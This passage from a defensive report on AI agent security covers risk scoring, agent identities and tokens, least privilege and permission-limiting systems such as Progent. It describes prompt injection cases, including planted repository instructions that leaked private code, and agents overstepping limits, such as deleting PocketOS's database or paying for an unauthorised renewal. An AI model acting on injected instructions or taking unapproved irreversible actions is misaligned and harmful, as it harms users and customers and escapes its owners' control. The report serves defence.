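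The data and action scores should describe the agent's reachable surface. The maximum completed effect is a check on the autonomy score, because an agent rated 2 should be unable to complete anything of consequence before a person decides. The blast radius shows whether the limits around the agent are good enough for its scores.

Suppose the operations agent can change any production server, but an enforced cap stops it after ten servers a night and the cloud provider holds every deletion for 48 hours. Its reachable surface is all the servers. Its maximum completed effect is ten broken servers by morning. The blast radius is an outage on those ten, with the deleted data still recoverable. The action score stays at 4 because, under the illustrative scales, a limit lowers a score only if it removes access or an action entirely. Caps, delays and approvals reduce the blast radius but not the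 data and action scores, so those scores still reflect what the agent could do if one of these controls failed.

Other authors use "blast radius" differently. Liu and colleagues score it by how many people the harm could reach, from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses it to measure how far apart two actions lie in an organisation's structure.

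### Rating the four agents

The documentation assistant scores 1 each for autonomy, data and actions. It suggests wording to a technical writer, who decides what to use. It reads manuals that anyone can download, and it cannot change them.

The support agent scores 2 for autonomy because it can't send anything until a member of staff approves it. It scores 3 for data because customer records are confidential and disclosing them would do serious harm. It also scores 3 for actions, because a reply that reveals another customer's address or promises a refund is hard to take back. Staff approval doesn't lower the actions score because it already counts under autonomy. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve actions without much thought. If staff approve replies faster than they could read them, the agent is in practice acting alone, and its autonomy score should rise.

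The medical-record summariser scores 1 for autonomy, 4 for data and 1 for actions. A clinician asks for a summary, reads it and decides what to do, and the agent can neither edit the record nor send anything. The data score reflects how much a leak of patient records could hurt people. The summariser's accuracy needs separate testing, because the action score does not cover the risk that a summary leaves out an allergy and the clinician relies on it.

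The operations agent scores 4 for autonomy, 3 for data and 4 for actions. It changes production systems overnight without supervision, and a bad change could stop the business or permanently destroy data. The logs and settings it reads contain customers' details. Its data score would be 4 if its credential also opened the separate servers that hold patient records. An agent that controls a server can usually read or destroy whatever is on it, even if its job doesn't involve that data.

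Averaging the three scores is misleading because it can hide a high one. The summariser averages 2 and the support agent about 2.7, so the summariser looks safer even though it has access to every patient's history. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case, a decision support system that averages 1.42 across their twelve dimensions, below the 1.5 at which medium risk begins. The system scores the maximum for data sensitivity because it reads regulated data, and their rule puts any agent with even one top score in the high-risk tier. FIPS 199 similarly rates a system by its highest potential impact.

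Taking the highest score is safer than averaging, but it loses information. Liu and colleagues rate four of their seven typical agents as high risk, three as medium and none as low. By the same rule, the summariser and the operations agent would both score 4, although the first mainly needs protection against leaks and the second against destructive changes. Keeping the scores separate preserves this difference, which also matters when deciding how much of each agent's activity to log.

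### How ratings go wrong

An agent should be rated by what it can reach, and the most common error is probably to rate it by its purpose instead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. Its owner would describe it as a small scheduling tool, but its data score depends on the most sensitive meeting in the company. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported on an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. A rating based on the agent's task would have missed the risk to other customers.

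The remedy is to take the facts from the systems that enforce access. A rater can list the permissions on the agent's credential, then test a few harmless actions that the agent should be unable to perform. The rater also needs to check shared services, because a narrow permission to use one can give an agent much broader access, as happened with the package repository and OpenAI's agents.

Careful people can still score the same facts differently, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge subjectivity as a main limitation of their framework. One of their examples seems to contain a mistake. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, and their rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. But their example transaction agent scores 1 for authority to act, the score meant for read-only or advisory agents. This makes it medium risk, when a 3 would have made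 it high risk. Having two people score each agent separately and then discuss any differences is an easy way to catch such errors.

The rating also has to cover an agent's tools as a set, because two tools that are harmless alone may be harmful together. OpenAI gives the example of combining access to sensitive data with a tool that sends messages outside, which creates a way for the data to be disclosed.

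Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, may go unrated because, as the agencies note, operators cannot always see them. Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest tier of any of its members. With separate scales for autonomy, data and actions, the equivalent is to take the highest score on each. If an agent rated 1, 4, 1 on those scales can pass its findings to one rated 4, 1, 3, the pair should score 4, 4, 3. This is worse than either agent's own rating because restricted data can now reach an agent that acts unattended and affects outsiders.

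Agents can also influence each other without any formal connection. In Parisel's model, one agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. To decide which of these links deserve attention, he compares the places where the first agent can write with the places where the second can read, and takes the largest distance between any two. The distance is

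*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1)

where *D* is the depth of the smallest organisational unit containing both places, and *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the places and of the units above them. Two places that have only the company as a whole in common (*D* = 0) are between 0.5 and 1 apart. Two places in the same department (*D* = 1) are between 0.125 and 0.25 apart, so crossing a departmental boundary always counts for more than sensitivity does. If the result reaches a threshold chosen by the organisation, the second agent's actions count toward the first agent's "effective autonomy".

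Two of the four example agents have such a link. The support agent stores its drafts in tickets, and the operations agent reads fault tickets at night. A prompt injection in a customer's message could shape a draft, which the operations agent might read before any member of staff has approved it. Parisel presents the model as a conservative screen, so a link does not prove that influence will occur. The distance also does not measure severity, since reading a file and deleting it are zero apart. The model is useful in practice because it prompts the support agent's owner to ask who else reads the agent's output.

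### When to rate an agent again

An agent's rating can become wrong even if nobody changes the agent. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain a write action after an update, and advises blocking the new action until the capability's owner has reviewed it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent whose permissions the organisation checked only at deployment. Other agents gradually came to rely on its output, so an attacker who compromised a minor tool in its workflow could alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

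Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and a certificate lapses if the agent's model, prompts, tools or operating environment change. OpenAI and Liu and colleagues list similar triggers for a new review. Combined with the errors above, they suggest rating an agent again when:

- it gains a tool, or an update changes what an existing tool can do
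- its credential opens new data, or someone puts more sensitive data where it can already read
- it needs fewer approvals, or the person who watched it stops watching
- its model, its instructions or the place where it runs changes
- it can start sub-agents, or another agent begins to read its output
- it does something that its rating implied it could not do.

Some of these changes leave no obvious trace, and nobody is likely to tell the security team that, for example, a colleague has saved the payroll in a shared folder. Each rating should therefore also have an expiry date, perhaps after a year for the documentation assistant and three months for the operations agent. These periods are also only examples, and an organisation whose suppliers update their tools every week may need shorter ones.

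## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

A rating is useful only if the company's systems can recognise the rated agent when it calls them. Often they can't, because the agent uses a person's login or an API key, a long string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on identity for agents, describes sharing logins with agents as common and long-lived keys as often the fastest way to get an agent running.

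If the support agent signs in as Priya, a member of the customer service staff, it can see everything in the customer database that she can, because it has no account of its own with permissions that could be reduced. The log also records the agent's actions as hers, so it can't show whether a burst of overnight reading came from the agent or from somebody who had stolen her password. A key shared by several agents is no better, because the log shows only the key, and replacing it after an incident interrupts every agent that uses it.

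NIST considers this worst where someone may later have to prove who did what, as with payments and health information. A borrowed identity also makes misuse harder to detect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that actions taken under a trusted identity look legitimate in the logs, and that detection software tuned to normal behaviour may miss them.

The agencies want each agent to have a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. OpenAI proposes that this identity cover the agent's software, the running copy, the task and often the session. If thirty copies of the support agent are running at once, an investigator needs to know which one read a record and for whom.

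### One request, step by step

Priya opens ticket 4812, a customer's complaint about a late delivery, and asks the support agent to draft a reply. The agent needs the customer's record. The steps below follow OpenAI's general description, but the details are invented.

1. Priya signs in through the company's usual single sign-on. The identity provider, the service that checks staff logins, issues a token that identifies her.
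2. The agent's runtime proves which workload it is. A workload is a running piece of software, in this case one copy of the support agent's harness. The platform that started it gives it a short-lived certificate, so nobody has to store a password in it. NIST names SPIFFE, an open standard for such identities, as one way to do this.
3. The company's authorisation server, which decides who gets which tokens, creates a task grant. This is permission for one task, with a stated scope and an expiry time. It links Priya, this copy of the agent and ticket 4812, and lets the agent read one customer's record and save one draft within the next hour.
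4. The model produces a tool call for the record. The harness sends the task grant and its own proof of identity to the authorisation server, which returns a token that works only at the customer database, only for reading that record, and only for 15 minutes.
5. The database verifies the token's signature, audience, expiry and scope. It then returns the record and logs both Priya and the agent.

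To save its draft, the agent needs another exchange, because the ticket system will not accept a token made for the customer database.

The certificate in step 2 should not grant access to anything by itself. As OpenAI writes, "A runtime credential is not task authority." The certificate also doesn't show that the agent is behaving well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents prove they are running expected, unmodified code, but an agent that has just read a prompt injection would pass this check because its code hasn't changed.

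Step 5 has to happen on every request. The agencies describe a support agent that relied on authorisation decisions saved at start-up. An attacker who had compromised its scheduling component could use those old decisions to reach account-management functions, and then the billing and refund agents.

### What the token contains

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), published as the internet standard RFC 8693, covers the exchange in step 4. It extends OAuth 2.0, the protocol that many services use to give one application limited access to another. The request must include a subject token, which represents the party on whose behalf the request is made. It may also include an actor token, which represents the party that will act. In the example, the task grant is the subject token because it identifies Priya, and the runtime's credential is the actor token.

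The resulting token might contain the following. The values are invented, and the field names come from the JSON Web Token, a common signed format.

| Fact | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | `sub` | Priya |
| Agent | `act` | Support agent, copy 7 |
| Task | Company's own field | Ticket 4812 |
| Audience | `aud` | Customer database |
| Permission | `scope` | Read customer record |
| Expiry | `exp` | 15 minutes after issue |

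The `act` field, or actor claim, distinguishes this token from one Priya might use herself. The field may be missing, because the actor token is optional and Jones and colleagues leave it to the authorisation server whether to issue a token that identifies both the user and the agent. An auditor should therefore open a token from the live system and look for the agent's name.

The task and scope fields also need care. RFC 8693 provides no field for the task, so a company has to add one and make sure that all its services interpret it the same way. An ordinary scope such as "read customer record" applies to every customer. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can describe a permission in more detail, down to the single record in the example.

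A single token requested for several services can grant more access than intended, because every requested permission applies to every named service. The support agent needs to read from the customer database and write to the ticket system. If it requested one token for both, it could also write to the customer database. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

### Acting as the user, as itself, or as both

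When an agent acts as its user, Priya, its token identifies only her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. The token can still be narrow and short-lived, which makes it much safer than her whole login, but neither the database nor anyone reading its log can distinguish the agent from Priya. Agents installed on a laptop often have this problem because they run under the owner's account and can open everything that account can. NIST suggests confining them to a container, an isolated compartment for running software.

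An agent can also act only under its own identity. This suits the operations agent, which works at night without anyone asking it to, and the documentation assistant, which reads manuals anyone can download. It suits the support agent badly, because that agent's account would need access to every customer that staff might ask about. A new employee with access to only a few customers could then ask the agent about the rest, making it a confused deputy.

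Carrying both identities, which Jones and colleagues call delegation, lets the database apply both sets of limits. It can refuse a record that Priya may not see, and also one that she may see but the agent may not. The support agent and the medical-record summariser should both work this way. This takes more effort because every service must be able to read both identities, and the company must write the rule that both need permission. If an older application recognises only staff accounts, a gateway in front of it can check both permissions and record the agent's name.

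### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

A model can repeat anything in its context, the text it receives as input. If that text includes a database key, an attacker can inject an instruction to reveal the key, and copies may remain in the agent's memory or logs. NIST reports that keys and tokens are often stored unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

A credential broker is a separate service that stores secrets and obtains tokens on an agent's behalf. When the model calls a tool to look up a customer, the harness passes the call to the broker, which attaches the token and forwards the request. The model gets the record without receiving the token. If a supplier accepts only long-lived keys, the broker can hold the key and use it only for agents that present a valid short-lived token. The supplier's log will still show only the key, so the broker's log has to record which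 agent made each request.

A broker protects the secret but not the data that the secret gives access to. An injected instruction can still make an agent request everything its token allows. An agent that can run commands on a laptop may also be able to read a key that the harness keeps in a file there.

People can also bypass the broker by typing a password into the conversation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. NIST notes that the protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, because an agent that obtains a user's password can impersonate that user.

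*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each conversation its own running copy of the agent, which receives a certificate when it starts. By default, the platform stops the copy and deletes its network identity after five idle minutes. The agent's tools run in separate containers from the process that drives the model, and the platform gives each secret only to the container that needs it. A gateway reads the agent's identity from its certificate and passes it on, so every internal service behind the gateway can identify the calling agent.

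When Agyn deletes an agent's identity, it keeps the conversation and the agent's files. The next message starts a new copy of the agent with a new certificate and the old files, so an investigator needs the conversation's identifier to follow one task across several copies. A malicious instruction saved in a file can also outlast the identity the agent used to save it.

Benkovich and Valkov claim that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials. Their design makes this plausible for secrets held in the tools' containers. But they built the platform themselves, and they compare its features with those of four rivals without reporting any attack tests.

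### When an agent starts sub-agents

Suppose the customer wrote in Portuguese and the support agent starts a sub-agent to translate its draft. The easiest method is to give the sub-agent a copy of the support agent's token. The sub-agent could then read the customer's record, which it doesn't need, and the log would attribute the sub-agent's actions to the support agent.

It is safer to give the translator its own workload identity and a narrower grant, which should expire no later than the original. The translator needs only the text of the draft, not access to the customer database. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents should delegate without approval only if the delegation has an explicit expiry and the system records the chain of grants. However, a separate identity adds little protection if the translator runs in the same process as the support agent and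 can read its memory.

Under RFC 8693, a token can record the chain by nesting one actor claim inside another, identifying Priya as the user, the translator as the current actor and the support agent as the previous one. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain through successive exchanges. One service might drop the support agent's name, and the next service couldn't detect the omission. They propose six formats, which differ in how much of the chain a service can see and whether it can verify what it sees. Until such rules are widely used, a company can keep the full chain in its authorisation server's log, provided every exchange goes through that server.

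### A 15-minute token and a 90-day key

A key valid for 90 days lasts 8,640 times as long as a token valid for 15 minutes. How much the shorter lifetime helps depends on how fast a thief works. The table uses an invented company with 200,000 customers and assumes that a thief steals the credential just after it is issued and that nobody notices.

| Stolen credential | Records copied at 2 a second | Records copied at 500 a second |
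|---|---|---|
| 90-day key, all customers | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 15-minute token, all customers | 1,800 | 200,000 |
| 15-minute token, one customer | 1 | 1 |

The slow thief needs about 28 hours to copy everything, so the token's short lifetime protects more than 99 per cent of the records. The fast thief finishes in under seven minutes, before the token expires, so the short lifetime protects none. Limiting the token to one customer protects other customers' records from both thieves. A short lifetime helps even less against destructive actions, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one request.

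Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give a similar example from the code-hosting service GitHub. A coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. If its user connects it with an older type of token that has full repository scope, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. They cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A read-only token limited to that public repository would have prevented this, but a shorter lifetime wouldn't have, because the agent was using a valid token at the time.

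Parkinson and colleagues regard the central difficulty as that a token narrow enough for one task is often too narrow for the next. For example, the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. Issuing a new token for each task helps, and deciding what each token should permit is a question of access limits.

Short lifetimes also fail if the thief can obtain another token. Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorisation server doesn't check who is asking, anyone with a stolen token may be able to exchange it for others. NIST recommends a further protection, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a cryptographic key so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Neither measure stops a manipulated agent from misusing credentials it holds legitimately.

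The authorisation server's token-signing keys need the strongest protection, because anyone who steals one can forge tokens for any user or agent. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens and take more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

No source prescribes 15 minutes. The examples in RFC 8693 use one minute and thirty minutes. A shorter lifetime means more exchanges, and an outage of the authorisation server stops the agents sooner. But each exchange also lets the server refuse an agent whose task has ended. This helps because, under RFC 8693, cancelling the task grant doesn't automatically cancel tokens already issued from it, so they may keep working until they expire.

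### Standards in late 2026

A company can build most of this from established standards, but the parts specific to agents are unfinished. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which produces practical security guides, began work on them in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper, outlines a possible project on applying identity standards to agents. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo later said the paper drew around 650 responses, and that more respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them.

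The August post on shared credentials followed, and in September NIST and CISA finalized their guidance on protecting tokens. The guidance is mainly for federal agencies and cloud providers, and covers token lifetimes, revocation and the reuse of stolen tokens. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that the final version adds some high-level considerations for AI.

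In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, presented ten principles with colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for agents with identities of their own, traceable to whoever launched them, and with minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but in mid-November NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* was still inviting comments and describing the project as a potential one. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.)

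NIST also has a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative, which OpenAI's guide lists among the frameworks and protocols now being adapted to agents.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received several relevant proposals. OpenAI cites one by Kasselman and colleagues, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, but notes that in August it was an individual draft and not an IETF standard. The proposal by Prasad and colleagues is also a draft. McGuinness (2026) says in a third draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing specifications lack a consistent way to show that an agent is acting for a user across different kinds of token. Two products may therefore both support RFC 8693 and still be unable to process each other's actor claims. A buyer can check for this by testing them together.

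MCP's authorisation rules also build on OAuth. The June 2025 version made authorisation optional, but a tool server that used it had to reject tokens issued for other services and was forbidden to forward the tokens it received. Because the protocol changes between versions, a deployer should check which version each tool server implements and test whether the server rejects tokens issued for other services.

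## Limiting access to what the task needs

Three limits decide what an agent may do at any moment. The user it works for has rights of her own, and the agent should not exceed them on her behalf. The agent also has a ceiling, which is the most its owner will let it do for anyone. Finally, the task grant covers only the job in hand. The agent's effective rights are the overlap of the three:

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

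Here *U* is the set of the user's rights, *A* is the agent's ceiling, *T* is the task grant, and ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets.

Suppose Priya asks the support agent to handle ticket 4812, and the company's template for complaints gives the agent more access than it needs. The rights below are invented.

| Right | Priya (*U*) | Ceiling (*A*) | Grant (*T*) | Effective (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
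| *a*: read this customer's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *b*: read another customer's record | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *c*: read the customer's linked business account | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *d*: save a draft in the ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *e*: issue a refund | Yes | No | Yes | No |

So *U* = {*a*, *b*, *d*, *e*}, *A* = {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} and *T* = {*a*, *c*, *d*, *e*}. The overlap of the first two is {*a*, *b*, *d*}, and intersecting that with the grant leaves {*a*, *d*}. Each limit removes one right that the other two allow, so the mistake in the template does no harm.

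The operations agent has no user when it works at night, so only its ceiling and the grant limit its access. Its owner may be tempted to use the rights of the engineer who scheduled the job in place of a user's, but they usually go far beyond what the job requires.

The rule can seem too strict. A manager who is not allowed to see individual salaries might reasonably ask an agent for her department's average. Letting the agent read the payroll and trusting it to reveal only the average would be risky. The company can instead build a tool that calculates the average outside the model, and give her permission to call it.

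Under least privilege, an agent's access also has to change as its task does. Wider access should require explicit authorisation rather than being inherited from permissions set at deployment. Singapore's IMDA likewise asks developers to limit the tools available to each agent and to enforce the limit through authentication and authorisation.

### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem arises because the request and the right to carry it out come from different parties. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker controls one minor tool in the agent's workflow. The attacker has no right to amend a contract but can send the agent carefully worded requests, which the agent carries out with its own, much broader rights.

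The overlap rule would stop much of this if the contract system applied it. The system would accept an amendment only if the user had permission to amend contracts and the task grant covered the amendment, and the attacker's request would meet neither condition. The rule would not stop an attack that stays inside a current task, such as persuading the agent to approve an inflated invoice it was already handling.

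Systems have to check rights at every call because any of the three sets can shrink while the agent is working. Priya may move to another team, the owner may lower the ceiling after an incident, or somebody may close the ticket. A system that checked rights only when the agent started would keep allowing calls that are no longer permitted.

Developers often have to add this check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits agent frameworks, the kits developers use to build harnesses, and finds that by default they control which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call. Such a framework can keep the support agent from using a refund tool. But once the agent has a tool for reading customer records, the framework doesn't check whether Priya may see the record the agent requests.

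*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between checking each call correctly and limiting an agent's access over its lifetime. An agent can pass every check and still have too much access. For example, if the support agent can still read a record after the ticket closes, an injected instruction could later use that permission, even though every past call was proper. Permissions should therefore end when the task that needed them ends.

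### Tools, arguments, data, destinations and numbers

The first limit is on which tools the agent has. OpenAI points out that approving a familiar service is different from approving everything it can do, since searching tickets, changing records, sending external messages and administering the service carry different risks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions. They also warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an attacker can influence the choice by writing one.

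A deployer can't count on an agent to pick the least powerful tool that will do, but removing the unnecessary tools solves the problem. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a lower-privilege tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30 per cent of cases. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), the study's benchmark grades tools on five levels of privilege, and its human reviewers discarded scenarios where the difference was ambiguous. The agents were therefore choosing badly in fairly clear cases.

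The next thing to limit is the arguments, the details the agent fills in when it calls a tool. A tool for reading customer records should accept only the customer named in the grant. Such limits work well for identifiers, amounts and recipients, which software can check against a rule, but badly for free text. For example, a rule can require the support agent to save its draft in ticket 4812, but no simple rule can detect another customer's address in the draft.

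*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting how much of a tool's output reaches the model and redacting sensitive fields. To answer a complaint about a late delivery, the support agent needs the order and the delivery address, but not the customer's date of birth or card details. Redaction helps the medical-record summariser less because almost anything in a record may matter to a clinician. Its main data limit is on whose records it can open, for example only those of the requesting clinician's patients.

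The agent should be able to reach only approved network destinations. For the operations agent, these might be the cloud provider's management service and the on-call engineer's pager. Its file access should be limited too, because an agent that can change system files may be able to undo the network limits, and one with open network access can send out anything it can read. OpenAI warns that a shell, a tool for running arbitrary commands, can bypass higher-level controls if it has unrestricted network access.

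An agent can get out through an approved destination, as OpenAI's agents did through the package repository in July. Even fetching a web page can leak data, because an attacker can trick an agent into putting a secret in the page's address. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers stop agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already publicly indexed, which blocks addresses invented to carry a secret.

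The last limit is on how many actions the agent can take. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows. Suppose the support agent may read 200 records a day at a company with 200,000 customers. Copying every customer's record would take 1,000 days, or about 33 days if 30 instances of the agent each had their own allowance. The cap should cover all instances together, along with any sub-agents they start. A cap can't prevent a disaster caused by a single action, such as the request that deleted PocketOS's database.

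### A permitted payment that nobody authorised

An action can pass several of these limits and still fall outside the task, as when OpenAI's invoice agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription. The tool, vendor and amount are all permitted, but OpenAI argues that the payment is unauthorised because renewing a contract has legal consequences.

The limits fail here because they don't specify what the payment is for. A better grant would let the agent pay only an invoice that matches a purchase order a person has approved. The payment system could check this by requiring the invoice and purchase order numbers, and it would refuse the renewal because it has no purchase order.

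The agent could get round this rule if it could also create purchase orders, so that right has to belong to somebody else. Some cases will remain unclear, such as an ordinary-looking invoice for a subscription that renews automatically, against an order that someone approved years ago. OpenAI's approach lets routine invoices proceed and sends any new commitment to an independent approver. That still requires a rule for recognising new commitments, and a cautious company might send every subscription payment to a person.

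### Dangerous combinations

Permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. The best-known example is the "lethal trifecta", a term that Parkinson and colleagues trace to a 2025 post by the software developer Simon Willison. An agent has the trifecta if it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to find the private data and send it to them.

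Removing any one of the three blocks this route. For an email agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests processing only messages from trusted senders, narrowing access to the inbox, or limiting outgoing mail to approved recipients.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published later in 2025, extends the idea. As Parkinson and colleagues describe it, an agent may have any two, but not all three, of the following in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally or change something. The table below applies both rules to the four example agents.

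| Agent | Sensitive data | Untrusted input | Sends data out | Changes systems or records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation assistant | No | No | No | No |
| Support agent | Yes | Customers' messages | After staff approval | Drafts only |
| Medical-record summariser | Yes | Possibly, in letters from outside | No | No |
| Operations agent | Yes | Text in fault tickets | Only to the cloud provider and engineer | Yes |

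If its network limits hold, the operations agent arguably avoids the trifecta because it has nowhere to send stolen data. It still breaks the Rule of Two, since an instruction in a fault ticket could make it damage a server. The support agent has the full trifecta, and the main safeguard is staff approval of its replies.

The trifecta concerns theft, so it doesn't cover an injected instruction to delete something. The Rule of Two covers more but still permits some harmful pairs of capabilities. For example, an agent that reads untrusted input and can change a public website could be tricked into defacing it without touching any sensitive data. Both rules also address only manipulation, but an agent can do serious damage without being manipulated. The PocketOS agent deleted a database without any malicious text, and the invoice agent can sign an unwanted contract while reading only genuine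 documents.

Another gap is that what an agent has read stays in its context after its permission to read it ends. Parkinson and colleagues propose that a session should keep its properties until its context is discarded, and that sub-agents should inherit them. An agent that had read both private code and untrusted text could no longer publish anything in that session, even after it gave up access to the code. This would also block legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner made an exception or a trusted process cleaned the material first. The restriction also could not cover data that the agent passed to an unrelated program.

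### Finding the smallest sufficient access

Several research systems try to determine automatically what access each task needs, because writing a separate policy by hand for every request would be impractical. This is difficult mainly because an agent often can't tell what a task requires until it reads material that may also contain an attack.

One approach is to set the limits before the agent reads anything untrusted. The coding-agent harness in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) predicts what a task will need before any repository text or tool output is available, and uses that prediction to limit authority for the whole task. Sub-agents can receive authority only within that limit.

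CaMeL, another design, turns the user's command into a program in a restricted language. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, a special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security policies. If the user asks the agent to email a report to the address in a colleague's message, the interpreter can trace the address to that message and block the email. These checks don't depend on a model recognising an attack, but their effectiveness depends on the quality of the policies.

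Fixing the limits early suits tasks with predictable steps, but it is awkward for a request such as "do what Alice's email asks", because nobody knows the steps until the agent opens the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses almost this example to show how permissions can change safely during a task.

In Progent, a policy lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use, and blocks everything else. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request. In one example, this policy permits only a search for Alice's email. The email contains a request to post a summary of recent messages to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for this. A solver, which compares the two policies mathematically, finds that the new one allows more, so the change needs approval. Once the agent has the user's Slack name,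 the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This change only narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.

One of the recent messages then contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model that updates the policy may follow it and propose adding the email-sending tool. But the solver will again identify this as an expansion, and the agent can't send the email unless the approver agrees. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that without explicit approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink.

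Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents with tools, and on ASB, another benchmark. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB. They say the agents remained useful in both, and that only 6 per cent of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. These results are strong, but benchmark tasks are tidier than a company's, and someone who has studied a particular deployment may find attacks the benchmarks lack.

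The design also leaves the hardest decision, whether to grant a request for more tools, to the approver. The legitimate request and the malicious one both came from emails, and the solver can't determine which the user would want. A company can set Progent to refuse all expansions, but that would have stopped the legitimate task. It can also set Progent to approve everything, which would give up the protection, or to ask a person.

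*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further problems. Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't address attacks that make an agent give its user false information. Its guarantees also depend on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when writing them. The same review warned that malicious tool results might cause an update to relax the policy. The solver's check on expansions now addresses this if the approver is attentive.

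#### When there is no single smallest set

MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues, works with the permission scopes that services already use. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, it ranks scopes by whether one contains another, then uses optimisation and a cost model to choose among the remaining possibilities.

The cost model is necessary because permissions can't always be ranked by whether one contains another. Suppose an agent has to find out why a parcel is late. It could do so with access to either one customer's entire order history or today's deliveries for every customer. Neither permission contains the other, and each may be the smallest of its kind that the service offers. Choosing between them means deciding whether it is worse to expose a lot about one person or a little about many. An organisation that uses such a tool should set the model's values itself,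 since a supplier's defaults may reflect different priorities.

#### Putting a price on access

In the "elastic least privilege" of Parkinson and colleagues, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within limits set by its owner. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling that forbids certain combinations of permissions altogether, including the one in the Rule of Two. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly, and the agent can see how much of it each option would use before choosing.

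The price per minute rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues multiply the power of the borrowed permissions by

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

where *φ* is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three properties in the Rule of Two, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The third would make it infinite, and the system refuses the request outright. Repeated requests raise the price further.

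The paper illustrates this with a simulated coding agent that has a budget of 600 units, refilling at 5 units a minute. To fix a failing build, the agent first borrows read access and adds write access only when it knows what to change. It uses 93 units and has write access for six minutes, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units. In a second task, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out, and the ceiling blocks every attempt to publish.

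Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to show how the model behaves, and they say that the simulation is not an empirical result. Even in the simulation, the budget let a manipulated agent read eight repositories. They acknowledge that limiting how long an agent has access does not limit harm in the same way, because a disclosure can take seconds. They want anything irreversible to be forbidden or to need approval each time. It is also unknown whether agents would respond sensibly to prices, since they might ignore them or save budget by leaving the task unfinished. The hard limits would hold either way, so the ceiling is the more valuable half of the proposal for now.

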